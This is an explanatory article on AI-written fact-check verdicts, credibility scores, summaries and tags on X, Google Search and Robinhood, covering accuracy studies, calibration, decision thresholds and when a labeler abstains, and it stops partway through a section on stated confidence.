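# AI-written labels, summaries and credibility scores on what people read

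## What are evaluative labels, and where do AI systems attach them?

An evaluative label is a short judgement, shown beside or above a text, of how true, reliable, slanted, important or favourable the text is. Fact-checkers, editors and stock analysts wrote such labels long before software did. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, now write large numbers of them for social media, search engines and brokerage apps.

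In an invented example, someone posts about a company called Tarnwick: "Tarnwick is recalling every pressure cooker it ever sold. Lids are flying off. Stay away." Tarnwick has in fact recalled one model, about 40,000 cookers, after twelve customers reported lids that opened under pressure. Nobody was hurt, the company will send a free new lid, and this is its third recall in two years. Four labels could appear with the post.

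| Form | The label on the post |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Misleading. The recall covers one model." |
| Credibility score | "Reliability: 34 out of 100" |
| Summary | "Tarnwick has recalled 40,000 pressure cookers after lids opened under pressure. It is the company's third recall in two years." |
| Tag | "Bearish" |

A verdict sorts a claim into one of a few categories, such as true, misleading, false or unverified. A reader can check the verdict here against the recall notice. A credibility score is a number or grade for how much to rely on a claim, an article or a whole outlet. It is harder to check, because a reader can't tell from the number alone whether 34 is the chance that the claim is true or a grade for the account that posted it. A tag is a word or two that places the item on some scale, here a financial one. "Bearish" means that the news is likely to push the share price down. A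 recall may do that even if the post describes it incorrectly, so the tag can be accurate when the post is misleading.

The summary in the table is also a judgement, though it looks least like one because every sentence in it is true. A summary has no room for all the facts, so its writer has to evaluate which of them matter. Another writer could have truthfully written, "Tarnwick will replace the lids of 40,000 pressure cookers free of charge. The company knows of no injuries." A shopper would probably picture a careless manufacturer after reading the version in the table and a responsible one after reading this version. The usual word for this choice of emphasis, order and wording is framing. A framed summary is harder to dispute than a wrong verdict because it contains no false sentence to point to.

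Unlike an evaluative label, a provenance label such as "AI-generated" describes how content was made, not whether it is true. Readers sometimes confuse the two. In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks*, 433 participants saw eight health posts laid out like those on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. GPT-4 had written all eight, four accurate and four false. A red notice of AI authorship appeared on posts at random, so it gave no clue to which were true. Even so, participants rated accurate posts as less credible and false posts as more credible when the notice was present. A survey from spring 2024 using eight posts is too little evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a provenance label can shift readers' judgements of credibility in the wrong direction.

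### How a labeler works

A labeler is the whole system that produces a label: the model, its instructions, the sources it searches and the rules for when the label appears. The instructions usually sit in a system prompt, which is text that the operator places before every request and that readers seldom see. Developers can also shape a model through post-training, in which they reinforce the kinds of answers they want after the model has learned from general text. A company can use either method to teach a model what a good label looks like, and can change either one without renaming the product.

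The Community Writer is a labeler with unusually full documentation. SpaceXAI, which runs X and makes the Grok models, uses it to draft notes for Community Notes. In that system, volunteers on X rate proposed notes, and those that people with differing viewpoints find helpful appear to everyone. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, as members of the team that runs it.

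The Community Writer first chooses which posts to label, starting from lists that X compiles from readers' requests for a note and questions such as "@grok is this true?" A small model then predicts which of these posts will get a note that raters find helpful, and the software drops most of the others. A note effectively needs ten ratings to succeed, so posts that few people see tend to be dropped at this stage. If the Tarnwick post came from an account with 200 followers, it would probably never get a label, and the missing label would not be evidence about the post's accuracy. Selecting posts by demand and visibility is a human decision, and X could have ranked them by potential harm instead.

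The labeler then looks for evidence. The Community Writer's models can search the web and X, open pages and inspect images and video. Operators decide which sources a labeler may search, but website owners can also block it. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a home-made note-writing bot for US elections and reports that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors. The bot therefore often had to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeated what an election official had already published. A regulator's recall page could be blocked in the same way.

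"Misleading" is too vague a criterion for judging posts until someone defines it. The word "every" makes the Tarnwick post false, but a person who reads it as a rough safety warning might let it pass. The Community Writer runs two models side by side, and they get their criterion in different ways. Grok 4.20 receives a detailed prompt telling it to consider whether the post is misleading and whether the error is substantial enough for readers to value a correction. CN Grok receives a short prompt, because post-training on Community Notes data has already shaped how it researches and writes. Either model may abstain (decline to write) when the post needs no context or good sources are missing.

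Another model then predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. In practice, a draft has to meet a standard of expected approval by raters, which overlaps with truth but is not the same. The designers chose this standard on the principle that users, not the company, should control which notes appear.

A threshold turns the prediction, which is a number, into a decision. A low threshold produces more false flags, meaning labels that mark true or fair items as false or misleading, while a high one leaves more misleading posts unmarked. The people who run the labeler have to choose where to set it. The Community Writer's staff loosen the filter where more readers have asked for a note, so a draft can pass on a famous post when an equally good one would fail on an obscure post.

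Wording is also a choice. Each AI model writes up to three drafts, and another program picks the one most likely to address the claim without adding opinion. "The recall covers one model" and "This post spreads panic about a recall" could be based on the same evidence. Whoever writes the prompts and selects the training data largely determines which version is chosen.

The last step is deciding which notes to display. On X, human raters make that decision, and the Community Writer withdraws its own notes when early ratings look bad, sometimes after only three. But the raters work within X's rule that it displays only notes calling a post potentially misleading, never notes confirming a post. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined posts whose accuracy users had questioned in early 2026 and found that volunteers had written 2,981 confirming notes on them, none of which could appear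 in public. If the Tarnwick post had been accurate, X could not have shown a note confirming it to the people who doubted it.

Figures from Miller and colleagues indicate how many posts these choices remove. Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the widest list of candidates held 682,889 posts, and the first filter kept 116,649. The models drafted notes for 76,787 of those, and the later checks let notes through on 8,981. In the end, 946 posts had a public note, or about one in 720 of the initial candidates.

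### Where the labels appear in late 2026

AI-written notes have grown from a pilot into roughly half of what Community Notes displays. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. A year later, the daily number of displayed notes, human and AI together, was 86% higher. In June 2026, the Community Writer alone supplied 52% of the notes that raters approved. These figures are X's own, but Indicator, which runs the *AI Community Notes tracker*, has similarly reported that eight bots write 50% of X's notes. Anyone may apply to operate an AI writer, and academics and independent developers do, but DiResta found that X itself runs the six that dominate.

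Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reports that X began testing Collaborative Notes in February 2026. When a volunteer requests a note, Grok writes a draft, and other contributors rate it and suggest changes. At first, only volunteers with a record of successful notes could trigger a draft.

Anyone who tags Grok under a post on X gets a public answer in the thread, with no vote beforehand. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines 169,137 of these requests and Grok's replies, collected from March 7, 2025, when X built the chatbot into the platform, to May 28. A language model sorted the requests by purpose, and two research assistants checked a sample of 500. Agreement was decent but far from perfect, so the shares are approximate. Requests for general information made up 36.6%, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, debate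 12.5% and humour 9.9%. Another 4.4% asked Grok to explain, summarise or translate a particular item. The verification and explanation requests, which most clearly call for a label on someone else's words, together make up a little over a fifth. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, and slightly more than half of the requests were in languages other than English.

Most users (76.8%) asked Grok only once. It replied in a median of 2.68 minutes, and the median reply got 44 impressions and no likes. Among the posts that users asked Grok about, 4.9% received any Community Note, and the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. In 85.7% of cases where a helpful note appeared, someone had already asked Grok. Bobek and colleagues collected these data in the feature's first three months, when many users may just have been trying it out, and before AI writers joined Community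 Notes. The gap in speed has probably narrowed since.

Wack and Warren's later study covers only verification requests. It uses a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok "is this true" or something similar. Of the 24,439 questioned posts that got an answer, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge 2.1%. (Another language model coded the answers, and it sometimes coded as "mixed" answers that human coders read as simply true or false.) Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred to unnamed reports or searches, so readers had no easy way to check the verdict. By October 2026, X was limiting these replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

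"Explain this post" is a separate feature on X, in which Grok writes background to a post for the person reading it. The output is a summary in the sense used above, so any slant would lie in what it includes. X has published the feature's implementation, including the prompt. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used that implementation to audit Grok's explanations of posts on abortion and traced a pro-life lean to one guideline that X gives the model.

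News publishers have experimented with automated bias tags. In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* introduced a tool that placed its opinion pieces on a scale from left to right and added AI-written opposing views beneath them. Such a tag indicates slant but not accuracy, since a strongly slanted column can still be factually correct.

Google's AI Overviews have a far larger audience than anything on X. They are summaries that appear at or near the top of search results. Google's Gemini models write them from indexed web pages and include links to the sources (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Google put their audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month in June, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. A person who searches for "Tarnwick cooker safe" would see one framing of the recall before any of the source pages, and might not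 read further. The EconoTimes article also cites a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results less often when a summary was present, though the study did not establish that the summary was the cause.

Haynes (2026) argues in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that AI Overviews, ordinary search and AI Mode, where users prompt Google's AI, are merging. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October.

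The clearest case in finance is Robinhood, a US brokerage app. Its *Cortex Digests* page describes short AI-written accounts of what may be moving the price of a stock or cryptocurrency, available to subscribers who pay $5 a month. A newer version covers the customer's whole portfolio. Robinhood states that a digest is neither research nor a recommendation, but it is still an evaluative label, because someone or something has to pick the event in the day's news that supposedly moved the price. Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* page lists inputs including news services, analyst ratings and other customers' trading activity, and explains that the company chooses stocks mostly by how many people view their pages. Guardrails check the text for factual consistency, style and compliance, though either of the two Tarnwick summaries would pass a consistency check.

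*The UK Investors Get New Robinhood's AI Tool* (Chmiel, 2025) reported that Digests had launched in Britain and that eToro and Interactive Brokers also had AI research tools. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced AI agents that can trade on a customer's behalf. Optional data subscriptions include a gauge of investor sentiment from Nasdaq for $10 a month. Customers approve each trade by default but can turn this off, in which case an agent may sell on a "bearish" signal that no person has read.

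## How often are AI labels right?

Checking whether a label is right requires a reference standard, a set of judgements to compare it with. For verdicts, these judgements usually come from professional fact-checkers, who often disagree. If one rates the Tarnwick post "false" and another rates it "misleading", no label can match both. It therefore makes sense to compare how often an AI's verdicts agree with fact-checkers' verdicts to how often fact-checkers agree with each other.

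Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, measured how often AI fact-checks agree with human fact-checkers and with each other. They collected 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. For a sample of 100 posts, they compared the bots' ratings with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the claim true and the other false. On the remaining third, their ratings differed less sharply.

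A sample of 100 posts gives only rough percentages, and the gap between Grok's agreement with fact-checkers and their agreement with one another has since narrowed. Wack and Warren cite a September 2026 revision of the paper, in which three hired professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap narrowed more because agreement among the fact-checkers fell than because Grok's agreement with them rose.

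A labeler can agree with fact-checkers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two of three fact-checkers rate a post "false" and the third rates it "mixed". Only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a labeler that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people (67%). A labeler that reliably found the majority view would therefore beat the human rate. One that only matched the human rate would agree with a given fact-checker about as often as a second fact-checker would. That is respectable, but at 59% agreement, a reader who consulted someone else would often get a different verdict.

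### Why the same model can score differently

In the 100-post sample, versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API (which lets software send requests directly to a model) agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did. Their agreement rates did not differ significantly from the human rate. The gap between the API versions and the bot could have several causes. An API user can choose the model version and write the instructions, while X chooses the version and system prompt for its bot. Researchers can also send their requests weeks after a post appears, when the web holds more evidence about it, while the bot answers within minutes. The overall agreement rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

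API access does not always give better answers than a model's website. In August 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported errors in tests of three Gemini models, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 through their APIs. Google replied that the Gemini website had consistently debunked the claims in question. An accuracy figure therefore applies to the particular labeler tested, not to every product with the model's name.

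The figures also apply only to the posts that people choose to question. "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, and Indicator reports that 447,083 posts tagged the bot to ask for a fact-check, some of them as jokes. Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and crowds did in earlier research. The bots' mistakes matter because their verdicts shift what people believe, according to a survey experiment in the same paper.

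### What fact-checkers' archives leave out

Many accuracy tests take their claims from fact-checkers' published work, which contains few true claims because fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of 115,952 verdicts from 39 organisations were "true". By contrast, Grok's clear verdicts on the posts that X users questioned in early 2026 split about evenly between true and false.

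The difference matters most for false flags. The table shows the results for a hypothetical labeler that flags 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones, applied to 1,000 claims from an archive and 1,000 questioned posts. Every claim is treated as either true or false.

| | Archive, 8% true | Questioned posts, 50% true |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 828 | 450 |
| True claims flagged | 16 | 100 |
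| Share of flags that are wrong | 2% | 18% |

The labeler is the same in both columns, but its flags are wrong about nine times as often on the questioned posts. A developer who tested it only on the archive would see the 2% and might set the threshold for flagging far too low.

AI verdicts can also be checked against Community Notes, but the two sometimes cover different things. Some posts that Grok judged true carried a public note calling them misleading. Wack and Warren used a language model to sort those notes, and it classified 37.4% as being about framing, context, outdated information or side details rather than the central claim. If a post gave the correct number of recalled Tarnwick cookers but didn't mention the free replacement lid, a "true" verdict from Grok and a note calling the post misleading could both be fair.

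A third option is to check one model against another. Wack and Warren ran a sample of the posts through a Perplexity model with web search. When that model reached a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These rates can't be compared with the 52.6% from 2025 because they exclude posts that Grok rated mixed. This level of agreement makes it unlikely that Grok's verdicts were random, but two models that use the same web pages can also make the same mistakes.

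### Finer verdicts and the value of evidence

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, rates claims in six categories, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on about 6,100 claims published between 2007 and October 2024. The models could also answer that they did not have enough information. They came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and the newest was from March 2025.

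The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that match PolitiFact's. Recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model reproduces. Suppose the model labels 100 claims "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact gave that label to 200, and 60 claims are in both groups. Precision is 0.6 (60 of 100) and recall is 0.3 (60 of 200). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.4 in this example. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all six categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

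Macro F1 can therefore be much lower than the percentage of correct answers. If 30% of the claims were "False", a model that always answered "False" would be right 30% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.08. Choosing "Mostly true" for a "True" claim also counts as a miss, just as "Pants on Fire" would, so some of the errors behind a low score may be small. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate on PolitiFact claims when the only categories were true and false, but identified just 10% of the "True" claims on the six-point scale.

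Without outside evidence, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, scored only 0.06 higher on average, and one of Google's scored slightly lower than its standard counterpart. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models scored lower with search than without it and almost never cited a page. A search tool helps only if the model enters useful queries and then uses what it finds.

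The largest gains came from curated evidence. The researchers built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, and software added the three, six or nine summaries most similar to each claim to the model's prompt. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

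But their test does not establish that much. Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the article about the claim itself was among the top three results 96% of the time. In most cases, the model only had to find the right summary and copy its verdict. This is useful because false claims often recur after they have been fact-checked, but it does not show how well a model can weigh evidence when nobody has published an answer. Removing the verdicts from the summaries would have made the test more informative. GPT-4o's good results with web search have a similar weakness, since 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article containing the verdict.

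### Before anyone has checked

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined Grok's replies about an AI-generated video posted during the June 2025 conflict. The video, which had more than 6.8 million views, supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv. Users asked Grok about it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of the replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute, so the answer a reader saw depended partly on chance. Its accuracy improved after the note appeared, and 67 replies cited the note as evidence that the video was fake.

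Grok sometimes declined to guess when evidence was missing. Another viral post claimed that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify this. That was the right answer, and it would have been a better answer about the video too.

These results are for Grok as it was in mid-2025. Indicator has since suggested that Grok may be right more often than wrong across many requests, but still strongly advises against relying on it for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict. Both judgements can be right, because most requests may concern claims with plenty of published evidence, while the errors cluster in the first hours of a crisis, when readers have the fewest other ways to check.

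### How far 2026 models agree

Newer models have replaced almost all of those in the PolitiFact test. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study published by the fact-checking company Lenz, covers five more recent models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. (Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 where it gave no valid answer.) All could search the web. Each had to rate 997 claims, recently submitted to Lenz by users, on a five-point scale from "True" to "False", and could not abstain.

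The models were unanimous on 37% of the claims. On another 40%, their verdicts differed by only one step on the scale, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On the other 23% they differed by at least two steps, and on 34 claims one model answered "True" and another "False". Unanimity was much rarer when the majority verdict was in the middle of the scale than when it was "True" or "False". Gemini rated 60% of the claims "True", compared with only 32% for Sonar.

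The study has no reference standard, so it does not measure accuracy directly, but its figures do limit how high accuracy could be if each claim has exactly one correct category. Even if the majority was right every time, one model was wrong on 246 claims and two were wrong on 274. On another 112 claims no verdict had a majority, so at least three of the five models were wrong. That makes at least 1,130 wrong answers out of 4,985, or 23%, so average accuracy on the five-point scale was at most 77%. It was lower if the majority was ever wrong.

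Many of these errors would be a single step on the scale, which may not matter much to a reader. Lenz also has an interest in showing that chatbots are unreliable, because it sells fact-checking. And people tend to submit claims that are hard to judge. Even so, the choice of model still matters, though models have improved. The models were highly confident in most of their answers, including many where they disagreed.

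### Ratings of whole outlets

Researchers usually check credibility scores for news sites against ratings from NewsGuard, whose journalists rate sites from 0 to 100, and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which grades their credibility as high, medium or low. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the homepages of 2,302 outlets to three models from 2024 (Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B) and asked them to call each outlet reliable or unreliable, without defining either term.

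The models agreed with 85% to 97% of NewsGuard's "unreliable" ratings. They did less well on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini wrongly called 33% of them unreliable. Medium-credibility outlets were again the hardest to rate. The models matched over 90% of MBFC's high and low grades, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable, while Gemini split them almost evenly. Neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is correct for a mediocre outlet, so part of this disagreement comes from the design of the label.

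The errors also had a political pattern. Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all three models rated right-leaning ones unreliable substantially more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. When the models rated an outlet unreliable, the words they picked out from its homepage included "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state". A homepage shows a lot about an outlet's topics and tone but little about whether it corrects its mistakes, which is part of what NewsGuard's staff examine. The models may have used political vocabulary in place of evidence they did not have.

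A model can also rate an outlet from its name alone, using what its training data contained about the site. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) cites an audit of nine models that worked this way. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical ranking, the models' ratings had a correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts and 0.79 with each other. The models evidently shared errors, which is a reason for caution when using one model to check another.

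Reputation can't be used to judge a month-old site, so Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that never receives the site's name. Llama 3.3 compares each article with Google search results and classifies it as factual, mixed or misleading. Articles from the site's latest year get full weight, those from the year before get half, and those from two years before get a third. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests, then converts the weighted totals into one of MBFC's five factuality ratings.

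On a sample of 300 sites, this system matched MBFC's rating 95% of the time, compared with 90% without the weighting by date. An older method that relies more on a model's prior knowledge matched 85%, and most of its errors were on the 30 sites that had appeared after the tested models' release. The decision tree learned from MBFC's own ratings, so the 95% measures how well the system imitates MBFC, and another rating service might disagree with both.

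### Summaries

A summary can contain a dozen claims, and a single verdict on the whole text doesn't show how many of them are right. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a 2026 study, split the Overviews that Google displayed in March and April into 98,020 claims and compared them with the pages the Overviews cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims.

If Overviews made five claims each, and every claim had an independent 11% chance of lacking support, 44% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. Unsupported claims probably cluster in certain Overviews, which would make the share lower. Support is also different from truth, because another page might confirm an unsupported claim, and a supported claim can be false if its source is wrong. For example, a summary of the invented Tarnwick post that linked to the post could pass this test while repeating the false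 claim that the company was recalling every cooker.

Tests with known falsehoods address that second problem. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) describes how NewsGuard and the US public radio network NPR wrote questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and many people see those summaries without choosing to consult an AI system.

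## What does it mean for a label to be calibrated?

Every labeler makes mistakes, so readers need some idea of how far to trust a particular label. One solution is to attach a probability to it, such as "80% likely false". Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and how often the claims are in fact false. A labeler is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(claim is false | score = p) = p

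The left side is the share of false claims among all the claims that get the score p.

Suppose a labeler scores 100 posts as 80% likely to be false, and 60 of them are false. A calibrated labeler would have had about 80, so this one is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because if each post independently had an 80% chance of being false, between 72 and 88 would be false more than 95% of the time. A smaller sample would be much weaker evidence. If a calibrated labeler scored only ten posts at 80%, six or fewer would be false about 12% of the time. A single post is almost no evidence, since if the Tarnwick post gets a score of 80% and is false, the right score could still have been 55% or 99%.

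A labeler can also be calibrated on one set of posts and not on another. The hypothetical labeler from earlier is right in 98% of its flags on a fact-checkers' archive but only 82% on posts that X users question. If a developer relied on the archive and added "98% likely false" to every flag, that figure would be far too high for the posts on X. Similarly, scores can be calibrated overall but too high for one party's posts and too low for the other's, which matters for neutrality.

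### Why calibration is not enough

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort the claims into bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are false. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more claims:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |average score in bin b − share false in bin b|

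Here n_b is the number of claims in bin b and n is the total. Suppose the labeler also scores another 100 posts as 20% likely false, and 20 of those are false. The gap is 0.20 in the 80% bin and zero in the 20% bin, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

Of the 200 posts, 80 are false, a base rate of 40%. A labeler that ignored the posts' content and scored every one as 40% likely to be false would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But its scores wouldn't help readers decide which posts to doubt, because they would all be the same.

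The Brier score does not have this weakness. It is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a false claim and 0 for a true one, so lower is better. When claims are grouped by their exact score, it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the share of claims with that score that are false, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the base rate, which is the share of all claims that are false. It is high when the scores separate false claims from true ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the claims and not on the labeler.

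| Scores given to the 200 posts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (overconfident) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 40% for every post | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% and 20% (corrected) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The overconfident labeler has a better Brier score than the one that always reports the base rate, even though its calibration is worse. Its overconfidence is easy to correct once someone has measured it, since replacing every 80% with 60% brings the reliability term to zero. Raising resolution is harder because the labeler needs better evidence about individual posts. The expected Brier score is lowest when the labeler states the true probability, so the score is a natural target for training.

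### From a score to a tag

Most readers see a tag or nothing, not a probability. The right threshold for showing the tag depends on what each kind of error costs. Let c_FP be the cost of a false flag and c_FN the cost of a missed falsehood. If a post is false with probability p, the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × c_FP, and the expected cost of leaving it unmarked is p × c_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

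p > c_FP ÷ (c_FP + c_FN)

If a false flag and a missed falsehood are equally bad, the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If a false flag is four times as bad, the threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8. By the same formula, an operator who flags only above 0.9 is treating a false flag as nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, perhaps without having thought about it that way.

This rule can fail badly if the scores aren't calibrated. Suppose a missed falsehood does one unit of harm and a false flag does four. If 80 of 100 posts are false, flagging them all does 80 units of harm, and so does leaving them all unmarked. But only 60 of the overconfident labeler's 100 posts are false. Flagging them all produces 40 false flags and does 160 units of harm, while leaving them all unmarked does only 60.

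How bad a mistake is depends on a value judgement, and it varies from post to post. Wrongly flagging a fair complaint about Tarnwick's customer service might embarrass the person who wrote it, but wrongly flagging an accurate warning about its lids might persuade someone to keep using a dangerous cooker. A platform that uses one threshold for everything in effect treats these mistakes as equally bad.

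Readers who see a bare "misleading" tag learn only that the post's score passed a threshold. If the threshold is 80% and the scores are calibrated, the tag would be wrong on about one in five posts scored at 81% and one in a hundred scored at 99%, but it looks the same on all of them. A post scored at 79% gets no tag and looks like a post that nobody checked. The tag also doesn't show how serious the error is. A labeler might be almost certain that one post gives the wrong date for a product recall and only fairly sure that another has invented a death, but both posts would get the same tag.

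"Likely false" is more informative if "likely" has a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses the word for probabilities of at least 66%, while US intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%. Without a published scale, readers have to guess which range applies. Auditors can't check the label's calibration either, because they have no number to compare with the share of "likely false" claims that are actually false.

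Numerical labels also need a definition. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight American AI users about indicators such as "85%" confidence on a chatbot's answer. Some thought the percentage was the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several people switched between meanings during the interview. "Probability that this claim is false" is a longer label than "confidence", but it is much harder to misread.

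### When to give no verdict

A labeler can also abstain. If a wrong verdict is five times as bad as an abstention, the labeler should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below one in five. It would then label a claim false if the probability that it is false is above 80%, true if that probability is below 20%, and unverified in between.

Researchers describe the results with two figures. Coverage is the share of claims the labeler answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Neither means much alone, because a labeler that answered one easy claim correctly and abstained on everything else would have a selective accuracy of 100%.

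*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tests a system that can answer "uncertain". The system uses GPT-5.4, which can search the web and academic papers and run code. There is no numerical rule for abstaining, so the model judges whether the evidence is good enough. It gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims (93.7% coverage) and got 87 of those right (97.8% selective accuracy).

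Abstaining on six claims did not reduce the number of errors. The same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain got 93 of the 95 claims right, and each version gave two wrong verdicts. The version that always answered also had the better Brier score, at 0.021 compared with 0.039. That comparison is a little unfair to the abstaining version, because Yang treated every abstention as a probability of 50%, and the six abstentions account for 0.016 of the 0.039.

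The claims were probably too easy to show what abstention can do. Even without tools, the model got 92 right, which left few errors to avoid. A more useful test would include fresh and disputed claims, like those that circulated in the first hours of the Israel-Iran conflict. It would also drop the six least confident verdicts from the version that always answers, so that both versions were scored on the same number of claims.

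### How often models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer a question instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience. The current version has 3,000 open-ended factual questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and refusals. This is roughly how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

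Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November, both at their highest effort setting. The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which lists results from before those two models came out, were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. OpenAI's models used to guess even more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. Both figures come from an earlier version of the test with easier questions, so the 51% does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse than GPT-6 Astra.

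A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 59% of all its answers were wrong. If it answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40. A low rate isn't enough to make a model good, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for incorrect ones and ignores refusals.

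Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since replaced, had the highest accuracy on the list at 68%. Its net score was 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Together with its guessing rate, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a model gains by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That is a low threshold for a labeler. If each wrong answer lost four points and each right one still earned one, the threshold would be 80% and the gap between the models would be much wider, with Gemini 4 Carbon at about 40 and Claude Fable 5.1 at about −20. These questions test recall, while most labelers can search the web, so the rates don't apply directly to them. But a model that tends to guess from memory may also guess when its searches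 find nothing useful.

### Does stated confidence help readers?

A calibrated score helps readers only if it changes which claims they believe. One idea is to make a model sound unsure when its internal confidence is low, so that readers know which answers to doubt. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by measuring how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the model's explanation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

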